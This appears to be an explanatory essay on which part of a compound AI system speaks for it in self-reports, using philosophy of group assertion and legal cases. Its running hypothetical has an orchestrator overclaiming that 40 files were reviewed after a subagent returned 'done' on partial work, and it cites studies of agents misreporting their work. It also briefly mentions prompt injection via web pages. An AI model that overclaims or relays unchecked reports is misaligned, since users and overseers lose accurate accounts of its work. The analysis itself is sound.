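# Which component speaks for a compound AI system when it reports on itself

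## How a compound AI system produces a report on itself

A compound AI system is a system whose output comes from several interacting parts, such as language models, tools (a web search, a program that runs code) and the ordinary software that joins them. The name comes from a post by Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory, which described how developers were increasingly getting better performance from combinations of parts than from a single model. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, represents such a system as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design that fixes how they interact. Two systems with the same L and C can differ in D, which determines what text each component receives and therefore what it can report.

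Compound AI systems often describe their own work. For example, a coding assistant ends a session by summarizing the files it changed, and a research assistant lists the sources it consulted. A self-report is a statement by some part of the system about the system's own actions, state, reasons or goals. The part that writes it may not have done, seen or decided what it describes, whereas a single model that does all the work in one conversation at least has that work in its context. This raises the question of which part's statement counts as the system's own account.

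### The parts

A component is any part of the system, whether or not it can produce statements. A search tool is a component, and so is a script that copies text. The components that write prose are mostly model instances, which are separate running copies of a language model. Each instance has a context, which is the text it receives as input for its next output. Two instances of the same model with different contexts have different information about the same job.

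The orchestrator is the model that divides a task, assigns the pieces and usually writes the final answer. A subagent is a model instance that carries out an assigned piece in its own context and returns a result to the orchestrator. A monitor watches other components and flags, blocks or describes what they do. The harness is the ordinary software that connects the components, passes messages between them and stores the logs. The trace is the stored record of messages, tool calls and tool results from a run.

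*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this layout a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates, and notes that the delegates generally cannot see the full task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends the layout as a starting point in *Building multi-agent systems*. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes the same layout in Codex, the company's coding tool, where the main agent keeps the requirements, decisions and final outputs, and the subagents send back summaries instead of their raw intermediate output.

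Both companies say that designers keep logs, search results and dead ends away from the orchestrator because a model can work less reliably as its context fills with such material. Much of the information loss in a self-report is therefore deliberate. An orchestrator that received everything its subagents saw would lose one of the main benefits of using them.

The orchestrator does not have to combine all the agents' outputs itself. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes "dynamic workflows", in which a model writes a program that runs the agents and merges their outputs.

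### An invented case: forty files

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a system to review 40 files. The orchestrator assigns 14 of them to subagent A, 13 to subagent B and 13 to subagent C. A and B read all their files. C reads 6 and returns only the word "done". The orchestrator tells the user that the system reviewed all 40 files, but a monitor has flagged C's run as short, and the trace shows that the subagents read only 33 files.

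The numbers in this example are neater than real ones, but the situation is common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested coding agents on feasible file-review tasks of this type, and the agents often left files unread and then reported a complete review.

### From the request to the answer

Information is first lost when the orchestrator divides the task. A subagent normally starts with none of the user's conversation. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents in its developer tools, the parent passes down only the text of the assignment, so that text must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. Otherwise, the subagent has to guess or do without whatever the orchestrator leaves out. *AppSci-Bench*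 (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, counted one narrow form of this omission. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had obtained the name of a required data field but never included it in any call to the coding subagent. That is a lower bound, because the benchmark counted a detail passed on too late as the subagent's own error. Such omissions are hard to spot by reading the assignment. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), which tests how well models write instructions for other agents, describes prompts that look clean but lack the background a subagent needs to do the work or to judge it.

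An orchestrator can also add errors. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that searched the web themselves with orchestrators that passed each lookup to a subagent. One question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, whose training data ended before the book appeared, asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, and its report was accurate about the song, but the user got a wrong answer about the novel.

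Something similar could have happened with C. If the user wanted every file read, but the orchestrator assigned C only to look for problems in a folder, then "done" might be an accurate reply to its assignment.

Each subagent then does its work in its own context. C's context holds six opened files and seven unopened ones, but nothing about A and B. Errors also stay in a subagent's context unless it reports them. In one lookup that Stojanovska and colleagues traced, a website's policy against robots blocked the subagent, the subagent did not report the block, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. When access to a page was refused, models that searched for themselves still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate every lookup. The gap may be partly because the orchestrator did not see the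 errors, but the comparison cannot isolate that effect.

Then the subagent returns its result. *RobotUse* (2026), which applies the design to controlling robots, has a compact formula for this step:

H<sub>i+1</sub> = H<sub>i</sub> ⊕ (g<sub>i</sub>, ρ(h<sup>(i)</sup>))

Here H<sub>i</sub> is the main agent's history before the i-th assignment, g<sub>i</sub> is the assignment, h<sup>(i)</sup> is everything that happened in the subagent's context, and ρ(h<sup>(i)</sup>) is the report drawn from it. ⊕ means "append". The full history h<sup>(i)</sup> never enters H, so the orchestrator learns about the subagent's run only through ρ unless it checks for itself. Designers can choose how much detail ρ includes. In *RobotUse* the report must give the outcome and the reason for it, the current camera image and any unresolved issues. In the 40-file case ρ reduced a history of six file reads to "done".

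A harness can partly fix this step. When a subagent hits a preset limit on its number of turns, Anthropic's software marks the returned output as partial, so the orchestrator can tell that the run is unfinished. The mark shows only how a run ended, so it would not have flagged C, which stopped by itself before reading every file. Developers can also write instructions that ask for the missing information. *Multiagent orchestration* includes a sample instruction, for a system that reviews contracts, to list a contract as not covered if an agent fails to read it. Such an instruction would have helped with C only if C had treated its seven unread files as a failure.

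Last, the orchestrator turns the three returned messages into a sentence for the user. It may not check them first. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5 model, which states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An orchestrator can also reject a correct claim. In another lookup from *Lost in Delegation*, the subagent correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the orchestrator relied on memory, decided on 2022 and wrote in its reasoning, "Subagent is wrong." So the final summary may be less accurate than the reports it is based on, as well as less detailed.

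More layers mean more summaries, and Anthropic's engineers compare the result to a "telephone game" in which each handoff degrades the message. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss in its chains of agents arose because each agent summarised the previous summary. The loss largely went away when each agent wrote its summary from the record.

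In many designs, nothing would respond to the monitor's flag. The flag goes wherever the designers sent it, perhaps to a dashboard or a human reviewer, and nothing in the case puts it in the orchestrator's context. A component with a checking role also isn't automatically thorough. *Building multi-agent systems* warns of verifying subagents that run one or two tests and declare success when those pass.

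### What the harness keeps

The log can contain material that never reaches the orchestrator. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a developer can reconstruct the whole run. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the company's toolkit for building agents also records model calls, tool calls and handoffs by default.

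Getting "33 files read" from such a log requires combining transcripts and deciding what counts as reading a file. Anthropic's tools store each subagent's transcript in a separate file. In the 40-file case, the orchestrator's transcript alone would show three assignments and three replies, with nothing to contradict the claim of 40. Smyth and colleagues had to add the subagents' records to the main one before they could count anything. They counted a file as read once one line unique to it had entered the context of the main agent or any subagent. This rule is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file by this measure read fewer than half of the lines. A count of 33 under the same rule could include files of which A read only a few lines.

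An overclaim is a report of work that the trace shows was not done. The orchestrator's "all 40" is an overclaim when checked against the whole joined trace. It is a relay when checked against only the orchestrator's own context, because C had reported "done" and the orchestrator had no evidence to the contrary. Both descriptions are correct, but the first matters when judging the system and the second when judging the component.

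### What a report can be about

"All 40 files were reviewed" is a claim about actions. Self-reports also contain other kinds of claims, and a component that is well placed to make one kind may not be well placed to make another.

| Kind of claim | Example from the 40-file case | Where evidence might lie |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | "The system read all 40 files." | Tool calls in the joined trace |
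| Present state | "No subagent is still working." | The harness, at that moment |
| Make-up of the system | "Three copies of the same model did the reading." | Configuration and run settings |
| Reasons | "C stopped because the other seven files looked like duplicates." | C's output, C's behaviour across many runs |
| Goals | "The aim was a complete review." | The request, the assignments, what the system does when completeness is costly |

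Claims about present state can be wrong even when every component is truthful, because one component may interpret a word differently from the component that used it. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which an agent managing the grid reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and invites residents to resume normal use. The surge in demand causes another blackout.

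The make-up of a compound system is not always obvious from inside it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a subagent can run with a different model, different tools and a different effort level from the main conversation, and an organisation's settings can replace one model with another.

Reasons are even harder to report. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* promises developers a trace of "which agent did what, in what order, and why". A log can record what each agent did and in what order, but it contains the "why" only as text that some model wrote or as a pattern that a reader infers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such pattern. The company's engineers found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit. C might have stopped for a similar reason, and no single tool call would show it.

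### Three meanings of "speaks for"

The phrase "speaks for the system" runs together three relations that often hold of different things.

A component may be authorised to state the system's account of itself, and that component is the appointed reporter. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* treats this as the designer's decision, and gives the first choice as "deciding who owns the final user-facing answer". In one pattern, a manager calls specialists as tools and keeps ownership of the reply. In the other, control passes to a specialist, which answers the user directly, so the appointed reporter can change during a conversation.

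A component may instead be a reliable source for the account. C's context is a better source than the orchestrator's for how many files C opened, and the trace is a better source than C's "done" message. Human organisations also separate the authority to speak from first-hand knowledge. A press officer can speak for a company about a meeting they did not attend, while an engineer who was there has no authority to comment.

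A statement may also make someone answerable for it. If a client releases software because it was told that "all 40 files were reviewed", the firm that sold the review cannot easily avoid responsibility for that statement by blaming C. The trace is accurate, but it is not a commitment to anyone.

### Four views and three questions

Four views compete over whose statements count as the system's account.

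1. The appointed reporter speaks for the system, so "all 40" is the system's account, and a false one.
2. The component whose word the system acts on speaks for it, so if the harness closes the job because C returned "done", then "done" is the system's position, whatever anyone tells the user.
3. Only the whole system can have goals to report, so no component's statement about its own aims settles what the system was trying to do.
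4. No component speaks for the system, because the record outranks them all, and the account is 33.

The views differ on three questions. The first is whether reports stay accurate through delegation. If the orchestrator's summary usually preserved what the subagents did, adopting the first view would lose little information, and the fourth would seldom give a different answer. The second is whether the speaker has special access to the system, as people are commonly thought to have to their own minds, or only reads messages about it as an outsider could. The third is how to weigh conflicting evidence, as when an auditor has "done" from C, "all 40" from the orchestrator, a flag from the monitor and 33 file reads in the trace.

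## First view: the component appointed to report speaks for the system

On the first view, the system's account of itself is whatever the appointed reporter, usually the orchestrator, says in that role. Other components may have better information, but on this view a subagent's message doesn't speak for the system, just as an accountant's working notes don't speak for a firm.

The argument for this view is mostly practical. A client who buys a review of 40 files can't question four model instances and then read a log. The client needs one answer to act on, and needs to know who is accountable for it. American litigants had this problem with companies, which could present a series of witnesses who each disclaimed knowledge of something the company knew. Lawyers call this tactic "bandying". According to Weil's *A practical guide*, a law firm's advice on pre-trial questioning, stopping it was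 one of the main reasons for the federal rule that makes a company choose someone to answer questions on its behalf.

A compound system can give a client the same runaround without anyone planning it. If the client asks about the seven unread files, the orchestrator can truthfully answer that C returned "done". C can truthfully say that it opened six files and doesn't know what the orchestrator told the client. A and B have no information about C's files. Every answer is accurate, but the client still has no account of the review. Appointing one component to report solves this because its answer counts as the system's, whether or not it is the best informed.

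### How one speaker's words become a group's

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses the term proxy agency for cases in which one person's or subgroup's act counts as the act of another person or group. Ludwig's "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014) treats the spokesperson as a standard example and explains it using John Searle's idea of a status function. Something has a status function when it can do a certain job only because people regard it as having that job. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, can buy things because buyers and sellers treat it as money. Ludwig argues that a spokesperson's announcement likewise counts as the group's because everyone involved, including the audience, accepts the spokesperson's role. The members contribute by granting the authority or by accepting the arrangements that grant it, so they all make the announcement together, although only one person produces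 the words.

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, denies that a spokesperson must be accepted in the role. In one of her examples, a police chief with sole power to appoint the department's spokesperson chooses a woman, Jane, in a town so sexist that the public ignores everything she says. Her fellow officers also refuse to accept her in the role. Lackey holds that Jane's statements are still the department's, because its procedures let the chief choose. Ludwig answers such cases by arguing that people who join an organisation thereby endorse its division of roles. Lackey replies with a recruit who joins the police only to undermine its policies. The recruit is a member and draws a salary, but counting that as accepting the policies would leave "accepting" with little meaning.

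Lackey's test is whether the speaker in fact has authority, which can come from several sources. Members can vote for a spokesperson, a monarch can inherit the role, and rebels can seize it. Authority can also build up gradually. When a protester named Mary first talks to reporters, she gives her own opinion of what the crowd thinks. If she keeps doing it and nobody objects, at some point her statements become the crowd's.

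Lackey distinguishes two kinds of group assertion. In the coordinated kind, all the members act together to convey one message, like stranded tourists who arrange the words "We Need Help" in the sand. In the authority-based kind, which she considers much more common, a spokesperson speaks for the group. A group G asserts a claim p in this second way if and only if p falls within some domain of topics and a spokesperson S meets three conditions:

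1. S reasonably intends to convey p through the content of what S communicates.
2. S has the authority to convey information in that domain.
3. S communicates p in virtue of being G's authorised representative.

None of these conditions depends on what the members believe. Lackey imagines that the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells them the company's position is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson says it does not. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, although none of its members believes it or has considered it.

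Lackey's main argument is that the group is the one asserting, because the duties that come with assertion fall on the group. People who assert something ought to have adequate grounds for it, and if someone challenges the claim, the group has to defend it. A spokesperson's job is instead to state what best reflects the group's view. A department chair who reported her private opinion to the administration would be doing that job badly. Lackey adds that belief works differently, since a client can authorise a lawyer to speak for them but not to believe something for them.

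Other philosophers dispute the conditions more than the conclusion. Townsend accepts Lackey's argument that the group, not the spokesperson, makes the assertion. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division into two kinds. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, argues that Lackey's account can't separate explicit statements from implications, or lying from misleading. This objection matters for self-reports because an orchestrator can overclaim without stating anything false. A client told "I went through the folder and found no problems" would probably take it to mean that someone read every file. An account of whose statement this is should also explain how much it covers.

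### Testing an orchestrator against the conditions

Coordinated assertion does not fit the 40-file case because it would require all the components to intend to convey the message together, and A, B and C never receive the sentence "all 40 files were reviewed". It still would not fit if the orchestrator pasted three reports into one document. Lackey classes an article whose authors each write a separate part as a collection of individual assertions.

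That leaves the authority-based kind, whose first condition is the hardest for software to meet. Lackey describes a committee whose three members each upload a piece of information to an automated system, which combines them and publishes a conclusion none of the members knows about. She denies that the committee has asserted the conclusion, because nobody intended to convey it. In her words, "we're learning from the system, not from the group". Some compound systems work almost exactly like this. In one of Anthropic's dynamic workflows, the program that merges the agents' outputs could count three "done" messages and print "40 of 40 reviewed" without intending to convey anything.

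An orchestrator that composes its own summary is a less clear case. It fits the summary to the request and can answer follow-up questions about it. Whether that counts as intending depends on what agency requires. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a dispute between a standard view, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and a functionalist view, which starts from interaction, autonomy and adaptability. Someone who holds that the appointed component speaks for the system can try to avoid this dispute. Fourie reports an argument by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez that groups of people have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, and that one way they get them is by declaration, as when the law decides to treat an entity as though it had intentions. An operator (the business that puts the system to use) could make the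 same declaration about its orchestrator, but the orchestrator's report would then be an assertion only in what Lackey calls an extended sense.

The second condition, authority, depends on who appoints the component. The developer decides which component's text reaches the user. The operator decides what the system is for and presents its answers to the public as reliable. A user can also appoint a component, for instance by telling a coding assistant to write the report that the user's manager will read. On Lackey's account, all three can confer authority, but whom the orchestrator speaks for depends on who appoints it. A business that puts an orchestrator in front of its customers has it speak for the business. Saying that the orchestrator speaks for *the system* further assumes that the system can be spoken for, as a company can. The first view can accept this without treating the system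 as a group agent with goals of its own, by taking "the system's account" to mean the account that the people responsible for the system put forward as the system's own.

Subagents have no opportunity to accept or refuse the arrangement. This is a serious problem on a strict reading of Ludwig, because every member has to contribute to the spokesperson's authority, and a subagent that receives only its assignment contributes nothing to it. One way around the problem is to count only the people as participants. Banknotes do not have to accept that they are money, and if subagents are instruments of the people who run the system, they do not have to accept the arrangement either. The problem hardly arises for Lackey, because Jane's colleagues do not have to accept her. But an orchestrator could not get its authority through silence, as Mary did. Lackey says that silence may confer no authority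 when those who stay silent are unable to object, and C never sees the report it would have to object to. The orchestrator's authority has to come from the system's design, just as Jane's comes from the police department's procedures.

The third condition excludes much of what an orchestrator writes. Lackey's example is a company spokesperson who tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence about smoking. He has authority to speak on the subject, but he is not using it. Similarly, an orchestrator is not speaking for the system when it reasons or sends messages to subagents. In the tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, an orchestrator wrote in its reasoning that its subagent had a novel's publication date wrong, but it still gave the user that date. The system's account was what the orchestrator told the user, not what it wrote in its reasoning.

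A spokesperson's authority also covers only certain topics. If the orchestrator in the file review announced that the vendor would refund the client's fee, it would be speaking on a topic no one had appointed it to address. Lackey calls a spokesperson who does this "rogue", and the statement is then the spokesperson's own. A spokesperson can also be rogue by speaking on the right topic for the wrong reason, for example as a whistleblower who tries to expose the company but botches the attempt. A "bad" spokesperson uses the authority they have, but gets the group's view wrong through incompetence or inattention. The group has still made the assertion and has to retract it. Lackey compares a rogue spokesperson's statements to words spoken under hypnosis, which a person can disown, and a bad spokesperson's to words spoken drunk, which call for an apology.

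By this test, the orchestrator that reported 40 files was a bad spokesperson, because it was answering the question it was there to answer and relied on a one-word message. An orchestrator that followed hostile instructions hidden in a web page would look more like the hypnotised speaker. But a rogue and a bad spokesperson can produce the same sentence, and they differ only in why they produced it. For a language model, that explanation is often unavailable, so an operator that wanted to disown an embarrassing report could always suggest that its orchestrator had gone rogue.

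### What an operator answers for

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal refused to let the airline disclaim responsibility for what its chatbot had said. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to give the discount, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

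Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers answered that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

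This is a small-claims decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley wrote to a lawyers' mailing list that its analysis of the problem was superficial (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. The decision also gives the first view less support than it might seem to, because Rivers treated the chatbot's words like any other text on the site and did not find that Air Canada had appointed the chatbot as its spokesperson. On that reasoning, the airline was responsible because it put the words in front of customers.

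Lackey's account and the tribunal's reasoning can lead to different results when a subagent addresses the user directly. In a handoff like those OpenAI describes, the specialist receives the authority to speak along with the conversation. But suppose the software displays C's "done" in a side panel while the orchestrator is still writing. On Lackey's account, C has no authority, so its message is like a statement by an employee who knows the company's position but does not speak for the company. On the tribunal's reasoning, the operator is still responsible for the message, because Moffatt had no way to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and a user looking at two messages in one window has no better way to tell. If the orchestrator and C contradicted each other and both had authority, Lackey would compare them to two lawyers whom a couple has hired without realising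 it. One lawyer says the client will settle, the other says the client won't, and the client has no position until someone resolves the conflict.

Lawmakers have since moved towards holding people and companies responsible. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In Australia, a parliamentary committee tabled a final report on AI on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22, as summarised in Neely's *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026), is that the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when AI agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible.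 EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that a separate Australian review raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

These measures don't settle how developers and operators should share the responsibility. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and those businesses are often less able to identify risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among the gaps in regulation. In the file review, for example, an operator that has read Anthropic's warning about unverified claims from subagents can add its own check, but it can't retrain the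 model.

### A statement can be the system's and still be false

The main objection to the first view is that appointing a component to report settles whose statement the report is, but doesn't make it true. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer, but did not find that the chatbot had described the airline's policy correctly. The other page was a better source for the policy on bereavement fares. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Moffatt could win only because the chatbot's answer was inaccurate or misleading.

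For many purposes, people want a self-report to be true. An engineer who needs to know which seven files to read gains nothing from learning that "all 40" is the system's official account. Neely similarly considers the explanation given by an agent that makes transactions to be worth very little in a dispute. Neely thinks companies should keep good records because they will have to answer for their agents, and without records they can offer only the agent's version.

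The best reply is that whoever appoints a reporter can also require it to find out what it doesn't know. American law has done this with corporate witnesses for decades. Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit can demand a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) from an organisation itself. The organisation receives a list of topics and names one or more people to testify about them. It "appears vicariously through its designee", in a phrase Colorado Lawyer (2024) quotes from the case law. The rule's text, reproduced in ALFA International's *Preparing a Client for a 30(B)(6) Deposition in the Future*, requires these people to testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization".

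The rule resembles Lackey's conditions in that the topics define a domain and the naming confers authority. Outsiders whom the organisation names must consent to testify on its behalf, but nobody asks the rest of the workforce whether they accept the choice. The witness doesn't have to be the person who knows most about the topic, but the organisation has to prepare the witness, which is why *Colorado Lawyer* describes the burden as considerably heavier than that of an ordinary deposition. In *ZCT Systems Group, Inc. v. FlightSafety, International* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma reasoned that because the witness is the "voice of the corporation", the corporation must prepare the witness to give binding answers. Courts enforce this duty. In August 2022 a federal court in Ohio sanctioned a party whose representative had answered "I don't know" more than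 100 times (Barclay Damon, *Federal Court Sanctions Party Where Corporate Representative Answered "I Don't Know"*, 2022).

*McIntyre v. BF Capital Holding LLC* quotes earlier decisions under which a designated representative's testimony binds the corporation, but that of an employee testifying as an individual does not. C's "done" would be like the individual employee's testimony. It could still be good evidence against the vendor, but it would not be the vendor's own answer.

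Most courts treat the witness's answers as "binding" only in a weak sense, according to a review of the case law that the American College of Trial Lawyers sent to the committee that considers changes to the rule (Silvestri, 2017). The other side can use the answers as evidence against the organisation, but the organisation can later correct, explain or supplement them, because they are not judicial admissions, which would put the facts beyond dispute. Four federal appeals courts took this position between 2001 and 2016. A minority of decisions have been stricter. In *Rainey v. American Forest & Paper Association* (1998), the court refused to let a company add a late affidavit that went beyond its witness's testimony. According to the review, such rulings are penalties for poor preparation and for attempts to manufacture a dispute at the last minute.

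The majority approach would suit the orchestrator's report well. The client could use "all 40" against the vendor, and the vendor could correct the figure to 33 once someone had read the trace. But a correction may come too late for a client who has already released the software, as it did for Moffatt, who had already bought the tickets.

A duty to find out would also have changed the report. The number of files C opened was reasonably available, since C's transcript was stored and the orchestrator could have asked C for a list. A sensible duty would have limits, because reading every transcript in full would bring back the clutter that subagents exist to keep out of the orchestrator's context. For a claim about how many files the system read, it would probably be enough for a short program in the harness to count them and pass the number to the orchestrator.

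The comparison with witnesses has two weaknesses. First, courts can fine a company that sends an unprepared witness, but fining a model makes no sense, so the duty to prepare it has to fall on the operator or developer that decides what the orchestrator can consult. Second, the penalty in the Ohio case was for too many answers of "I don't know". A developer who trained an orchestrator to avoid that answer, without giving it a way to find out, might well get more overclaims. "C reports that it has finished, and I have not checked" would have been a much better answer than "all 40" from an orchestrator that had only C's one-word message to go on.

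### Adding up what the components know

A reporter required to state what the organisation knows faces a further problem when each member knows only a part. The best-known American answer is the collective knowledge doctrine, which a federal appeals court endorsed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not file the reports on time. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge when they divide work and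 should not escape liability by doing so.

On that approach, the system in the 40-file case knew that its review was incomplete. The orchestrator's context held the number 40 and the word "done", while C's context showed seven files still unopened. Together the two contexts contradict the report, and the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the orchestrator had passed on C's message in good faith.

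Critics think the doctrine is too broad. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge" (1997) that the precedents do not support it, and that the bank's case is better understood as wilful blindness, in which the bank deliberately avoided learning the facts. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a case about false claims for government money. It rejected an instruction that let the jury find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining what different employees knew, even if no single employee had guilty knowledge.

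The critics have a point about blame, because pooling facts can show that an organisation had the information it needed but not that anyone meant to deceive. A lie requires a speaker who presents as true something that speaker believes is false, and no component in the file review had both the true count and the job of reporting it. As an account of available information, though, the doctrine fits compound systems better than banks, because a program can join the subagents' stored transcripts in seconds, while nobody can combine tellers' memories that way. The reporter could therefore consult a record of the components' combined information.

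### The 40 files on the first view

The system reported that it reviewed all 40 files, which is false. The vendor that put the orchestrator in front of the client has to answer for that report, and can't avoid this by pointing to C. C's "done" and the monitor's flag are internal messages, not rival statements by the system. They are evidence, and a properly prepared reporter would have taken them into account. The trace's count of 33 shows that the report is wrong and gives the vendor the figure for its correction, but it doesn't replace the report as the system's account.

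If the orchestrator had handed the conversation over to C, "done" would be the system's own answer. As a reply to "Did you read all 13 files?" it would be false, and the vendor would be responsible for it, just as it is for "all 40".

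## Second view: the component whose word the system acts on

The second view holds that a statement is the system's own when it governs what the system then does. Suppose an orchestrator tells a client, "We will not change the production database." If the subagents leave the database alone because of that decision, the orchestrator has spoken for the system. If they change it anyway, the orchestrator made a wrong prediction about other components, whatever role the designers gave it.

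The idea comes from how people speak about their own minds. Someone who says "I'm going to resign" has usually made a decision and is telling people what to expect, rather than inferring it from evidence about their own behaviour.

### Answering a question by deciding it

The philosopher Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) is about why people have special authority about their own beliefs and intentions. Moran (2004) explains in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* that people can usually say what they believe or intend without observing themselves, and that listeners trust them more for it. This is odd because on most subjects a claim made without evidence deserves less trust.

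Moran distinguishes two kinds of question. A speaker answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering a state of mind that already exists, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Questions about belief are often deliberative too. Someone asked whether they believe it will rain thinks about the weather, not about themselves, and in reaching a conclusion they form the belief they then express. Moran calls such an answer an avowal. First-person authority is the speaker's standing to settle such a question, which nobody else can settle for them.

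Accuracy alone doesn't give a speaker this authority. Jane Heal's review, *Moran's Authority and Estrangement* (2004), describes an imaginary woman who can diagnose her own psychological states very reliably, as a psychoanalyst might. Her authority about herself resembles the authority she could have about another person, because she can report a state without endorsing it. A component that read every log and predicted the subagents perfectly would be in the same position. It would be an excellent source on the system, but on the second view it would not speak for the system.

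In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran also says that this authority holds only as far as a person's reasons determine their attitudes, and he calls the capacity to determine attitudes this way "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Someone with a phobia may conclude that spiders are harmless and still be terrified of them. The gap can be much wider in a compound system, because one component reaches the conclusion and another acts, and often only a text message connects them.

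### Giving up excuses

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, applies the idea to organisations in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He distinguishes reporting one's own attitude, avowing it and promising by which excuses the speaker keeps. Someone who merely reports an intention, as they might report a friend's, can later say that they misread the evidence about their own mind, or that they changed their mind. Someone who avows the intention can still say that they changed their mind, but not that they misread the evidence. Someone who makes a promise, which Pettit elsewhere calls a pledge, can use neither excuse.

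| Kind of statement | Example | "We misread our own intention" | "We changed our mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "Judging by past runs, we probably intend to leave the database alone." | Available | Available |
| Avowal | "We are not going to change the database." | Given up | Available |
| Pledge | "We promise not to change the database." | Given up | Given up |

A speaker who gives up an excuse has more to lose by being wrong, which makes the statement more believable. Even someone who has made a pledge can still be excused for practical reasons, such as a broken leg. Pettit, in *Minds that speak form commitments and community*, adds that people can pledge intentions but not beliefs, since nobody can sensibly rule out changing a belief when new evidence arrives. He summarizes avowing and pledging as "I speak for myself, not about myself".

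Pettit argues that a company's authorised spokespeople can do the same for the company. If its officers sign a loan agreement under its rules, disaffected shareholders can't claim afterwards that the officers got the company's intention wrong. The officers "made up the mind of the corporation", in Pettit's phrase, rather than surveying the members and reporting the result. They could do so because the members have committed themselves to living up to what the officers say. Proxy agency and Lackey's conditions explain whose act a spokesperson's statement is, and Pettit's account adds what the other members have to do afterwards.

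In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) concludes that a group's statements about its own attitudes are always avowals. The authorised voice creates those attitudes, so it can't have misread them.

This account doesn't transfer fully to software. A human avowal is credible partly because the speaker has a reputation to lose. A subagent that stops existing when its task ends has nothing comparable at stake. The operator has a reputation, but it didn't write "we will not change the database", so a client needs some other reason to believe that statement, such as access controls that prevent the change or a record of subagents doing as the orchestrator said.

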